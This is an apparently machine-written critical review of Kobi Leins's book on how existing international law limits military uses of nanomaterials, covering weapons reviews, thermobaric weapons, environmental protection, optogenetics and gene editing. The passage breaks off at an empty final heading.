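# Kobi Leins's New War Technologies and International Law: the legal limits to weaponising nanomaterials

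## The book and its method: a weapons review for nanomaterials

*New War Technologies and International Law* (2022) is a book by Kobi Leins about the legal limits on weapons that use nanomaterials, which are materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre. No treaty deals with these materials by name, so Leins asks what older treaties and customary law already forbid. She checks three technologies against the law, as a defence ministry's lawyers should do before their forces adopt a new weapon. She concludes that existing law covers most military uses of nanomaterials if states apply it in good faith, and that the main gap is the protection of the environment in war.

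Leins is an Australian lawyer who has worked on governments' compliance with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. When Cambridge University Press published the book in early 2022, she was a senior visiting research fellow at King's College London and a non-resident fellow of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

The book grew out of Leins's doctoral thesis at the University of Melbourne, *International Law Applicable to the Use of Nanomaterials in War* (2020), which is free to read and has the same seven chapters. Chapter 1 sets out the question and the method, and chapter 2 describes the three technologies. The next four chapters cover treaties, customary international law (rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law), environmental law and human rights law. Chapter 7 makes recommendations to scientists,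 governments and armed forces.

In the 2022 Carnegie Council podcast *New War Technologies & International Law*, Leins said the book grew out of a series of conferences on new weapons where "quantum, cyber, and nano" shared one short session at the end and she kept hearing that no law applied. "My book is a map," she said, meaning a survey of existing rules, made before anyone asks for new ones.

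### Nanomaterials and the three claims

A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Particles of a few nanometres occur naturally in volcanic ash and sea spray, and human bodies have largely adapted to them. Leins is concerned with engineered nanomaterials, which can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. Much of the difference comes from surface area. A round particle of diameter *d* has a surface area of 6/*d* per unit of volume, so grinding a metal powder from grains of 10 micrometres to 100 nanometres gives the same mass of metal a hundred times the surface. A solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface, so the finer powder can burn much faster. Nanomaterials may also be stronger than the bulk substance, conduct better or resist chemicals better. Some are more poisonous. In the interview, Leins gave the example of silver, which can be toxic as nanoparticles but which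 the chemical weapons treaty does not prohibit.

Military interest in nanotechnology is large. According to the thesis, the United States government had put nearly $24 billion into civilian and military nanotechnology between 2001 and its 2017 budget. Much of the military research never appears in public reports or patents, so an outside reviewer like Leins has to work from the open literature.

Leins argues that states must legally review every weapon, and every way of fighting, that uses nanomaterials. She also argues that such a review must consider more than the laws of war, because environmental law and human rights law continue to apply in wartime. So does the old law of usufruct, under which someone may use another's property but must not ruin it.

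The third claim is that some of this law is too weak, especially where it protects the environment. Leins's main example in the interview was the Environmental Modification Convention, a 1970s treaty that followed the American use of the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam. It bans the hostile manipulation of natural processes where the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Leins objects that intent is very hard to prove, particularly when nobody fully understands what a new material does, so a state could say it did not know. She also notes that nanoparticles left on a battlefield may pass into water and food and build up over decades, in small doses that no single attack would account for.

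Leins's case for new environmental law rests on a general argument about toxic residues rather than on the weapons review. Chapter 5 of the thesis, on the environment, is the only legal chapter that does not go through the three technologies, because she finds that two of them pose no threat to the environment and that the risk from the third is unclear.

### One technology at a time

Leins reviews each use of nanotechnology separately because she thinks size is a poor legal category. "Do we have a treaty on regulating big things?" she asked in the Carnegie Council interview. A nanoparticle in an explosive raises questions about blast, burns and fragments, while a laser small enough to act on single nerve cells raises questions about biological agents and torture. She had already called for an individualised approach to each technology in an article written during her doctorate (Leins 2017).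 According to her thesis, civilian regulators had come to see nanotechnology as a set of platforms on which other technologies rest, while writing on military uses still treated it as one thing. Leins thinks treating it that way is dangerous because a reviewer who thinks about "nano" in general can miss the risk of the particular device.

The three cases are thermobaric weapons with nanoparticles, optogenetics and genetic modification. A thermobaric weapon is an explosive that draws oxygen from the surrounding air and injures mainly by blast and heat. Optogenetics makes nerve cells produce light-sensitive proteins so that light can control them. Leins chose these cases because different bodies of law apply to them and because they were at different stages of development when she wrote. Weapons makers had already put nanoparticles into thermobaric explosives. Optogenetics was a well-funded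 civilian research field with early human trials for treating eye disease. Doctors had tried gene editing on people, but Leins found no public literature on a military use.

Leins calls the exercise a "proof of concept", which seems accurate. Three dissimilar cases can show that existing law applies to very different uses of nanomaterials. They give weaker support to the broader claim that the law is adequate in most instances, because she picked the cases for variety and left out others, such as miniature nuclear weapons and enhanced soldiers, that might have supported it less. Genetic modification also fits the book's title only loosely, since DNA has nanoscale dimensions but editing a gene need not involve an engineered particle.

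### The Article 36 review

The book is modelled on the weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Means are weapons and equipment, and methods are the ways forces use them. The state must check the weapon against the Protocol and "any other rule of international law" that binds it, so the review can also cover environmental and human rights law.

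A new or modified weapon triggers a review, but scientific research in general and the mere sale or transfer of a weapon do not. Leins argues that any weapon containing nanomaterials should count as new, because the materials are unfamiliar, may last a long time and may be toxic. On this view, a state that replaces the metal powder in an existing bomb with a nanoscale powder would have to review the bomb again, even if nothing else changes.

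The Article's list of stages that require a weapons review begins with "study", which points to an early start, but the thesis accepts that the duty arises only once someone is openly considering a technology as a means or method of warfare. That moment used to be easy to identify, but it is harder now that armed forces fund a good deal of university science. Leins told the Carnegie Council about a researcher at a defence conference who was working on ways to block enzymes in the human body. She asked him whether he had thought about how someone might use it, and he replied that it was "really interesting research". By the time such work becomes a recognisable weapon, she said, so much money has gone into it that a review comes almost too late. She wants the people who write a project's first specifications to check them against the law. The thesis leaves open exactly when military funding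 turns research into the study of a weapon.

Military lawyers usually do the review, sometimes with civilian lawyers or a committee. For a rifle and its ammunition, they can ask an engineer fairly simple questions that can be answered with well-known physics. For nanomaterials, civilian scientists hold most of the knowledge about toxicity, and much is still unknown. The weapons lawyer William Boothby, whom Leins cites, expects that reviewers of such weapons will need more scientific information than before. The philosopher Rob Sparrow suggested to Leins that reviewers should know the technology but be independent of the group proposing it. Such people are scarce in a small field.

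For weapons already in service, Leins turns to Article 82 of the same Protocol, which requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders. A weapon may be lawful in one use and unlawful in another, so approval before deployment cannot settle every later case. Together, the two Articles provide for a check beforehand and advice during the fighting. To make the duty work, Leins proposes putting scientific advisers beside the lawyers, since no lawyer can judge on the spot how an invisible particle will behave in a particular street or water supply. Article 82 itself mentions only legal advisers.

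Whether Article 36 binds every state is disputed. Some important military powers, including the United States, have not ratified the Protocol, so the duty could bind them only as custom. A customary rule needs consistent state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires that practice. Natalia Jevglevskaja argued in a 2018 article that the review duty lacks both. Leins replies that the duty is still customary, because every state must ensure that its weapons comply with the law and can do so only by reviewing them. She then calls the question moot, because states need the reviews in any case and many of those that make or buy weapons carry them out. Sweden and the United States set up formal procedures in 1974, before the Protocol existed.

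This is sound advice to a government, but it doesn't fully answer Jevglevskaja, because a duty to review weapons differs from a duty not to use unlawful ones. Suppose a state outside the Protocol fields a nanomaterial weapon without a review, and the weapon turns out to be lawful. The state has broken the law only if the duty to review is customary. Otherwise it has merely been careless, and other states have no legal ground for asking to see a review before the weapon reaches a battlefield. For materials whose harm may appear only years later, that request would be most useful before the weapon is used.

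### Reading treaties older than the technology

Most of the treaties that a reviewer must apply date from before anyone could engineer matter at this scale. To interpret them, Leins relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 31 requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 allows recourse to the drafting history where the meaning remains unclear. The thesis is not quite consistent about the weight of these elements. Leins calls her approach textual in chapter 1 but primarily teleological (guided by the treaty's goal) in chapter 3. In practice she relies mostly on purpose. She found no court decisions on military nanomaterials and no public record of state practice, so she argues by analogy from chemical and biological weapons.

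Leins's main example of why good faith matters comes from the First World War. In 1899 a peace conference of 26 states at The Hague adopted a declaration against projectiles whose object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". (The body of the thesis twice attributes this wording to the 1868 Declaration of St Petersburg, which in fact banned small explosive projectiles; the footnotes cite the right source.) In 1915, at Ypres, German troops opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy lines. Germany argued that a canister is not a projectile, which was true. When its army later fired gas in shells, it argued that the shells were meant to injure with shrapnel and that the gas was incidental.

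Leins treats this as a plain case of bad faith, and the drafting history mostly supports her. The Russian delegation first proposed a ban on all such gases. A delegate from Austria-Hungary objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas, so the Russians protected ordinary shells by narrowing the text to projectiles meant to spread it. Nothing in the exchange, as Leins recounts it, suggests that delegates wanted to leave armies free to release gas by other means. She also quotes the German commander at Ypres, who found the order repulsive but obeyed it because war "knows no exception". He was appealing to necessity, and does not seem to have thought that the declaration's wording made the attack lawful.

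The American judge Evan Wallach is more cautious about the same episode. In *A Tiny Problem with Huge Implications* (2009), he lists further German arguments, including that the Allies had used gas first and that the gases were not poison, and he thinks the treaties of the time contained real ambiguities that all sides exploited. He adds that the United States defended its use of tear gas in Vietnam partly by relying on the French text of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Most states rejected both the German and American readings, but both had some plausibility, and Wallach concludes that anyone relying on a weapons treaty should expect a government at war to look for loopholes.

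The 1925 Geneva Protocol was a response to the gas warfare of the First World War. It bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other" gases, "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and bacteriological weapons. The phrase about analogous materials came from the Treaty of Versailles, and Leins reads it as a deliberate attempt to avoid the kind of technical loophole Germany had used. On her reading, a nanomaterial that an army uses for its toxic properties is "analogous" to a poisonous gas whatever its size. Wallach's research into the drafting supports this reading, because it shows that the drafters knew of fine particles that passed through gas masks and so had weapons other than gases in mind. The Protocol bans only use, but two later treaties also ban development and stockpiling. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 covers biological agents and toxins that have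 no peaceful justification, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, covers chemical weapons.

The word "analogous" leads easily to the argument from functional equivalence, which holds that a nanomaterial is banned if it does what a banned substance does, whatever its size. Leins credits this argument to Wallach in chapter 3 of the thesis, but her footnote cites David Marcus, and in chapter 1 she credits Marcus directly. Marcus's 2003 article is about famine, and argues that man-made famines are often functionally equivalent to genocide. The confusion comes from a footnote in which Wallach cites Marcus as an example of international law recognising functional equivalence in another field. Wallach himself applied the argument to nanoweapons, although Robert Pinson, a legal writer who favoured a new treaty, had already suggested that nanotechnology might be a "functional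 equivalent" of a chemical.

Wallach is also less certain than the thesis makes him. He starts from a scenario that the US Army's Environmental Policy Institute published in 2005, in which soldiers die with the symptoms of nerve gas while their chemical detectors stay silent. He then separates three kinds of weapon:

- Nano-sized particles of a banned chemical. The CWC plainly covers these, since the substance is the same and the treaty sets no minimum size.
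- Nano-sized carriers that deliver a banned chemical to particular cells. The CWC covers these too, because its definition of chemical weapons includes devices designed to release toxic chemicals.
- "Nanomimics", hypothetical machines that would produce the effect of a poison by mechanical means, for instance by blocking an enzyme in the nerves.

Only the mimics need functional equivalence to be covered by the CWC. The treaty defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", and a government could say that a machine has no such action. Wallach writes that the real question is whether functional equivalence is "sufficient as a matter of international law", and that the answer depends largely on good faith. He thinks the arguments for coverage are so strong that denying it would breach the duty to interpret treaties in good faith. Even so, he suggests that states consider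 amending or clarifying the CWC, because of states' past conduct.

The treaty text already covers a known poison made in smaller particles, without any need for the doctrine of functional equivalence. For a device that produces the same result by another route, the doctrine is a good argument, but no court has tested it on nanomaterials, and Leins presents it as more settled than her source does. If the argument fails, such a device might be covered only by the word "devices" in the 1925 Protocol, which would make it unlawful to use but perhaps not to build and store.

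### Six treaties and three technologies

A table in chapter 3 of the thesis shows which weapons treaties apply to which technology. The version below corrects some labels. The original numbers the incendiary weapons protocol II instead of III. It dates the blinding laser protocol to 1998, when it entered into force, although states adopted it in 1995. It dates the CWC to 1992, but the treaty opened for signature in January 1993. The last three treaties in the table are protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons.

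| Treaty | Thermobaric weapons with nanoparticles | Optogenetics | Genetic modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | In specific circumstances | Yes | Yes |
| CCW Protocol I, non-detectable fragments (1980) | In specific circumstances | No | No |
| CCW Protocol III, incendiary weapons (1980) | Yes (but "unlikely" in the thesis's text) | No | No |
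| CCW Protocol IV, blinding lasers (1995) | No | In specific circumstances | No |

"Yes" in the table means that Leins considers the treaty applicable, not that it bans every use of the technology. Two entries for thermobaric weapons are doubtful. The table has "Yes" under incendiary weapons, but some thirty pages later Leins finds it unlikely that the incendiary weapons protocol would prohibit thermobaric weapons, because they work mainly by blast. The table also has "No" under the Geneva Protocol, although Leins holds that the CWC would forbid an army to deliberately spread unexploded thermobaric fuel as a poison, and the Geneva Protocol's ban on "poisonous or other gases" ought to cover the same act.

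## Thermobaric weapons with nanoparticles

An ordinary explosive contains a chemical that supplies oxygen, and this chemical makes up much of its weight. A thermobaric weapon takes oxygen from the air instead, so nearly all of its charge can be fuel, and the explosion is hotter and reaches further. According to Leins's thesis, temperatures close to the blast can reach 2,500 to 3,000 degrees Celsius. The explosion produces a pressure wave, then a partial vacuum that sucks air and debris back in.

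The pressure does most harm to the ears, sinuses, lungs and intestines, because they contain air. It can also throw people hard enough to break bones. Depending on where they stand, victims may also suffer burns, wounds from flying brick and rock, or suffocation in smoke and toxic gas. Other explosives cause the same injuries, as Leins notes, so the wounds alone do not put thermobaric weapons in a separate legal category. These weapons differ mainly in how well their blast travels round corners and into shelters.

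Nanoparticles make the fuel react faster because they have more surface area. In one set of experiments that Leins cites, a charge with nanoscale fuel delivered 40 to 45 per cent more total impulse (the push of the blast added up over its duration) than a reference charge. A weapons maker can therefore build a stronger weapon of the same size or a smaller one with the same effect. The weapon still works like other thermobaric weapons, so most of Leins's analysis would apply to any of them. The nanoparticles matter legally mainly because they affect the area the blast covers and the residue it leaves.

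### The weapons treaties

Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers weapons "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury". It excludes munitions that combine blast with an additional incendiary effect if that effect is designed for use against military objects, such as vehicles and buildings, and not specifically against people.

Leins writes in her text that this definition is "unlikely" to cover thermobaric weapons, but answers "Yes" in her table. "Unlikely" fits the definition better. She argues for coverage because the nanomaterials are there mainly to produce heat and vacuum, but the definition depends on what the whole munition is for, and extra heat from one ingredient does not change that purpose. *Are Thermobaric Weapons Lawful?*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the West Point military academy,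 also concludes that they are not incendiary weapons. *Detonating the Air* (2023), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, treats them as blast weapons that no treaty specifically covers.

Coverage by Protocol III would change less than the table suggests, because the Protocol restricts incendiary weapons without banning them. It protects civilians, chiefly by forbidding air-dropped incendiary attacks on military targets in populated places, but gives soldiers almost no protection. In the 1970s, 23 states formally proposed a complete ban, which would have protected soldiers too, but the proposal failed. SpaceWar quotes a Human Rights Watch report that criticises the Protocol because the words "primarily designed" exclude multipurpose munitions such as white phosphorus, and because the rules are weaker for weapons launched from the ground. Both features would have to change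 for the Protocol to restrict thermobaric rockets, with or without nanoparticles.

CCW Protocol I bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. It was a response to weapons that scattered glass and similar material, which made wounds harder to treat without military benefit. The Lieber Institute's *Are Molotov Cocktails Lawful Weapons?* explains that a petrol bomb built mainly to injure people with undetectable splinters would be unlawful, but one that burns a vehicle and happens to throw splinters would not. By the same reasoning, particles that lodge in a victim's lungs after a thermobaric explosion are a side effect of the blast.

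Leins also questions whether a nanoparticle is a "fragment" under Protocol I, and whether its presence in the body is an "injury", since scientists do not yet fully know what it does there. Researchers have found metallic nanoparticles in human brains and suspect a link with Alzheimer's disease, but they often cannot tell where the particles came from. Leins concludes that Protocol I probably does not apply unless someone added the particles primarily to cause lasting harm.

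To support that exception, Leins compares thermobaric weapons with dense inert metal explosives (DIME), which spray a fine tungsten powder that is lethal over a small area. Thomas Faunce, a legal scholar, has argued that Protocol I could cover DIME because surgeons can neither find nor remove such small particles. Tungsten left in the body is a real health concern, since in one experiment that Leins cites, pieces of tungsten alloy embedded in rats quickly produced tumours that spread. But the comparison is legally weak because the metal in DIME strikes the victim, while the metal in a thermobaric weapon is fuel and most of the injury comes from pressure.

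The thesis also confuses tungsten with depleted uranium. Its environmental chapter discusses DIME under a heading about depleted uranium and calls the tungsten powder radioactive. It also presents Yugoslavia's 1999 case against ten NATO states as a complaint about DIME, when it concerned depleted uranium. Tungsten is not radioactive in any practical sense, so a reviewer can learn little about DIME from evidence on uranium munitions, and even less about thermobaric residue.

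The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) matters only when the fuel does not explode. One common fuel is poisonous to breathe, and in 1993 the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which Leins cites through Human Rights Watch, judged unexploded fuel to be about as lethal as most chemical agents to people caught in the cloud. Whether its release counts as chemical weapon use under the CWC depends on the purpose. An army that releases the fuel unlit to poison people is using a chemical weapon, but one whose rocket leaks fuel after failing to ignite is not. This distinction is legally sound but easy to abuse, since an army could describe any unlit cloud as a malfunction, much as Germany called the gas in its shells incidental.

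### Unnecessary suffering

No treaty bans thermobaric weapons, so their legality depends mostly on the customary rules that govern all weapons. One of these rules protects soldiers from weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Military manuals give barbed lances and poisoned projectiles as examples. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". A weapon that causes terrible wounds may therefore be lawful if no less harmful weapon would achieve the same military objective.

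In the 1990s Robin Coupland, a former war surgeon at the International Committee of the Red Cross, tried to measure the suffering that weapons cause. His SIrUS project (short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering") used medical data on the war-wounded to propose criteria. One was whether a weapon killed more than a quarter of its victims on the battlefield or more than 5 per cent of those who reached hospital. Others concerned permanent disability, the size of wounds and whether doctors had a proven treatment. A thermobaric weapon fired into a bunker could plausibly fail the criteria on its death rate alone. But the criteria measured only suffering, and governments could object that they left out military need. The Red Cross withdrew the proposal in 2001.

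Leins calls the SIrUS project academically sound and reports strong resistance from states, but her example does not show resistance to SIrUS itself. Russia and France had told the International Court that the rule against unnecessary suffering could prohibit a weapon only if states agreed to ban it by treaty. As she acknowledges, they were not discussing SIrUS, and the Court gave its opinion a year before the SIrUS report appeared. Their argument helps explain why a numerical test was unwelcome, since it would have taken the decision away from governments. The Court rejected the argument and held that the rule binds every state, but it did not say how to measure suffering.

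Without a measure, Leins gives different answers in different places. In her treaty chapter she writes that thermobaric weapons are "most probably already prohibited", partly because of the suffering they cause. In the next chapter she says their use in bunkers would "almost inevitably" break the rule, and a page later that it could be lawful in very specific circumstances. This last view is the easiest to defend. Injuries are worst in a bunker, but military need may also be greatest there, because thick walls protect the people inside from ordinary explosives. To show a violation, a critic would have to name another weapon that could defeat the same fighters with less suffering. *Detonating the Air* finds thermobaric weapons lawful in most circumstances, though it advises against using them in populated areas.

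Leins also suggests that a smaller weapon with nanoparticles might help an army avoid causing superfluous injury. That seems wrong for soldiers within the blast, who suffer just as much when its radius is smaller. A smaller radius would benefit only the people outside it, and other rules protect them.

### Fighters and civilians in a cave

Three of those rules matter most here. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that an army cannot direct at a military target. Precaution requires an attacker to check the target, choose the means that endanger civilians least, warn them where possible and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

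Armies have often used thermobaric weapons in caves and bunkers, and Leins applies these rules to such attacks. In the 1980s, Afghan fighters used caves to shelter from Soviet attacks, but Afghans also used caves as hospitals, schools and places of worship. Civilians in Syria later hid from the war in caves.

Suppose a commander learns that 30 fighters hold a cave with an ammunition store, and that 40 villagers have taken shelter there. The fighters and the store are lawful targets, but the villagers remain civilians even though they are sheltering with fighters. The commander must find out as much as possible about who is inside. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Leins concludes that a commander who never tried to find out cannot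 plead ignorance.

The commander must then consider other methods, such as waiting or guarding the exits, and whether a warning is possible. If the commander still chooses a thermobaric weapon, all 40 villagers count as expected deaths, because the blast will fill the cave. Villagers who went there deliberately to shield the fighters also count in full. Leins takes this view from Ian Henderson, an Australian military lawyer, who makes an exception only for people who physically block an attack. To judge whether the toll is excessive, she also borrows the test of whether the commander would accept it if the cave were in home territory under enemy occupation and the villagers were compatriots.

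On these figures the attack would be very hard to justify. If there were 30 fighters preparing an imminent assault and two civilians in a side passage, it might be lawful. Leins leaves that possibility open, as does James Fry, whom she follows on cave warfare and who presumes such attacks are unlawful, with very limited exceptions. But elsewhere she writes that thermobaric weapons should not be used in bunkers where civilians hide, and that it is hard to imagine any use that would satisfy the principle of distinction. The second claim is too strong, because a strike on an isolated bunker that holds only soldiers would satisfy that principle.

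Nanoparticles could help civilians in some settings. If they allow a smaller charge to destroy a fortified room, the family in the next building may survive, and Leins accepts that such a weapon could make it easier to comply with the law. The duty to choose the least harmful means might even require an army that owns the smaller weapon to use it, although lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to scarce and expensive technology. A smaller charge would help much less in the cave, where everyone shares the same enclosed air. Some of the research she cites also aims at a larger fireball and a wider blast. A reviewer therefore needs test results for the particular munition, because nanoparticles could either enlarge or shrink the danger area.

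The war in Ukraine drew public attention to these questions soon after the book appeared. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine's ambassador to the United States said that Russia had used a "vacuum bomb" that killed 70 soldiers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia's Use of Thermobaric Weapons in Ukraine* (2022). Reporters had already seen Russian TOS-1 launchers, which can fire up to 30 thermobaric rockets. In March the British defence ministry said that Russia had confirmed using the TOS-1A, according to The Canary's *Thermobaric weapons are truly terrible says the UK* (2022).

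Legal commentators mostly applied the general rules. The Human Security Centre's *War in a Vacuum*, on the legality of the TOS-1A, notes that no treaty specifically covers thermobaric weapons, unlike landmines or chemical weapons. The Lieber Institute reports that some critics call them inherently indiscriminate, which would make them unlawful everywhere. That goes too far, because if the 70 dead in the reported strike were soldiers and no civilians were near, the attack broke neither distinction nor proportionality. A salvo of 30 rockets into a town could break both. In November 2022 more than 80 states, not including Russia, endorsed a political declaration on restricting explosive weapons in populated areas, but it is not legally binding.

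### Residue and the environmental gap

All these rules deal best with harm that a commander can foresee when attacking, so Leins turns to environmental law for harm that appears later. She finds the environmental risk of thermobaric weapons unclear and not necessarily large enough to cause harm. Batteries, fire retardants, coatings and tracking devices may leave more nanomaterial behind than these weapons do. In the Carnegie Council interview, she said that women and children are often the most exposed because they work the soil and collect the water.

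Two treaties from the 1970s deal directly with environmental damage in war, and Leins thinks both set their thresholds too high. They use similar words with different meanings:

| | Environmental Modification Convention (1976) | Additional Protocol I (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Hostile manipulation of natural processes | Any means or method intended or expected to cause the damage |
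| Threshold | Widespread, long-lasting *or* severe | Widespread, long-term *and* severe |
| Area | Several hundred square kilometres | No agreed figure |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | Decades |

Suppose repeated strikes leave metal particles in a valley, rain carries them into one town's wells, and people fall ill 20 years later. The Environmental Modification Convention would not apply, because the army was not manipulating a natural process. Additional Protocol I covers expected side effects as well as intended ones, but damage to one town's wells is hardly "widespread". Nobody may have known enough to expect the illness when the army fired, either. The Protocol's drafters apparently thought that even the battlefield damage in France during the First World War fell below its threshold. The United States rejects the Protocol's environmental rules as "overly broad and ambiguous".

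Leins considers other rules that might protect the environment, but each has limits. Usufruct, the old rule that a temporary holder of land must not ruin it, applies only to occupying powers. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes severe environmental damage a war crime, but it keeps all three conditions from Additional Protocol I and also requires the attacker to have known that the damage would be clearly excessive.

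Her best precedent is the United Nations Compensation Commission, which dealt with claims after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and set fire to more than 600 oil wells. It awarded $5.3 billion of the $85 billion claimed for environmental damage, including over $243 million for monitoring and assessment. Leins values it because it put a price on damage to nature itself. It is a weaker precedent for nanomaterials than she suggests, because the Security Council had already declared Iraq liable for all damage from an unlawful invasion, so the claimants did not have to meet the thresholds in the table. The people whose wells were poisoned could not rely on such a resolution if the state that fired the weapons was fighting a lawful war.

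Leins relies on the precautionary principle for harm that science cannot yet measure. In the version that states adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. She wants every review of a weapon with a new nanomaterial to include an environmental impact assessment. The Trail Smelter arbitration is an early model. In that case, a tribunal ordered interim controls on a Canadian smelter while experts studied what its fumes did to American farms.

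It is disputed whether the precautionary principle binds armies. In 1995 New Zealand argued before the International Court that customary law required France to carry out an environmental assessment for its nuclear tests. France questioned whether the principle was binding law, and the Court did not settle the point. The legal scholar Lesley Wexler has raised the practical objection that too much caution about new weapons may keep older, dirtier ones in use. The smaller thermobaric charge, for example, might spare civilians today but leave a toxic residue for their children. Leins notes the objection but does not explain how a reviewer should weigh a probable immediate benefit against an uncertain future harm.

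Leins therefore wants a new treaty with thresholds suited to slow and invisible harm. She doesn't think treaties alone would be enough, so she also calls for detailed guidance in military manuals. The Red Cross has worried that valuing nature for its own sake could weaken the protection of people, and some states fear that it would put legitimate targets off limits. Leins dismisses the Red Cross's concern too quickly, in a single sentence, because a commander may have to choose between a route through a wetland and one through a village. Her case is stronger where protecting nature also protects people, as it does with drinking water.

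The thesis described a proposed Global Pact for the Environment as somewhat promising. The draft would have required "all feasible measures" to protect the environment in armed conflict, without setting a threshold of damage. In 2019, however, governments chose to work towards a political declaration instead of a treaty.

In 2022 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, completed 27 principles on protecting the environment in relation to armed conflicts. Several come close to what Leins proposed. One extends the Martens Clause to the environment, a reading she had argued for. The clause dates from 1899 and keeps "the dictates of the public conscience" in force in cases that treaties don't cover. Another principle applies distinction, proportionality and precaution to the environment. Under a third, the parties to a conflict are to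 seek to remove toxic remnants of war, or make them harmless, as soon as possible.

The principles are not a treaty, although some restate binding law. They also retain the "widespread, long-term and severe" threshold for the ban on destructive means and methods of warfare. The town with the poisoned wells would now have a better argument for a clean-up but would still struggle to show that the attack itself was unlawful.

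## Optogenetics and genetic modification

Optogenetics and gene editing change cells inside the body, whereas thermobaric weapons injure people from outside. The two technologies therefore fall under treaties on biological and chemical weapons that hardly matter for explosives. Both are used in medicine and research, and as far as the open literature shows, nobody has built the weapons Leins reviews here.

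Most nerve cells do not respond to light. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen cells the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein, usually carried by a modified virus. Light of the right colour then switches those cells on or off. Different opsins respond to different wavelengths, so the field needs very small lasers that produce precise colours, which nanotechnology can help provide. Leins cites experiments in which the technique restored vision in blind mice and increased or reduced pain in others. Human trials for diseases of the retina followed in 2016.

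Gene editing alters a cell's DNA. The best-known method, CRISPR-Cas9, comes from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A guide molecule leads the enzyme Cas9 to the right place in the DNA, where it cuts. Edits to eggs, sperm or embryos can pass to later generations, while edits to other body cells affect only the patient. Leins's statement that CRISPR-Cas9 "uses bacteria to modify genes" is inaccurate, and the inaccuracy matters legally. The enzyme originally came from bacteria, but the method does not require putting bacteria into anyone.

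In February 2016 the US director of national intelligence listed gene editing among the threats from weapons of mass destruction. He cited its low cost, wide distribution and dual use (it can serve civilian or hostile ends).

### What the two conventions ban

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article 1 does not mention use, but in 2011 the member states reaffirmed that hostile use is effectively a violation. The treaty has no inspectors, and it does not list banned germs because the same virus may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme.

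The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does have inspectors. It has 193 member states, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2021), which implements the treaty. Purpose also matters under the CWC, but the treaty first defines the substance. The text on the OPCW's website defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" through its "chemical action on life processes". Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that suit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, research, law enforcement and military uses that do not depend on toxicity.

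### Optogenetics: the virus and the light

Leins bases her treaty argument about optogenetics on the virus. She holds that an army would violate the BWC by giving enemy soldiers the virus, even if the virus did nothing and nobody ever switched on the laser. The treaty's wording supports her, because Article 1 prohibits agents based on their purpose, whether or not they make anyone ill. The laser would probably be unlawful too, as equipment designed to use the agent, although Leins does not make this point.

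Germany's military manual expressly states that the BWC's prohibitions cover genetic engineering and genetically altered microorganisms. Leins found no such wording in other manuals and worries that other armed forces may not realise the ban reaches this far. Proving a violation would be a bigger difficulty, because a clinic and a weapons laboratory could hold the same virus in similar amounts, and the BWC provides no inspectors to check what it is for.

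Her table also has "Yes" for optogenetics under the CWC, but the thesis gives almost no argument for it. A lawyer could argue that the opsin is a chemical and that its reaction to light is a chemical action on a life process. But the protein does nothing harmful until light reaches it, and light is not a chemical, so the BWC is a much safer legal basis than the CWC.

If a future device could disturb nerve cells with light alone, without any virus or added gene, neither convention would apply as worded, because the device would use no biological agent, toxin or chemical. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans "devices" only if they are analogous to poisonous gases, which a beam of light is not in any ordinary sense. A beam with the same effect as a nerve agent could be treated as functionally equivalent to one, but that reasoning would also turn many other disabling weapons into chemical weapons. Leins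 expects her legal analysis to apply to other ways of controlling the brain, but the treaty part of it would not apply to a method without a biological or chemical step.

One treaty, CCW Protocol IV, bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such a weapon in battle. Leins concludes that the Protocol would forbid an optogenetic device built to blind permanently but would allow one that blinded temporarily. Researchers value optogenetics because they can switch off its effects, so the Protocol would cover few of the weapons she has in mind.

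### Gene editing: is Cas9 a chemical weapon?

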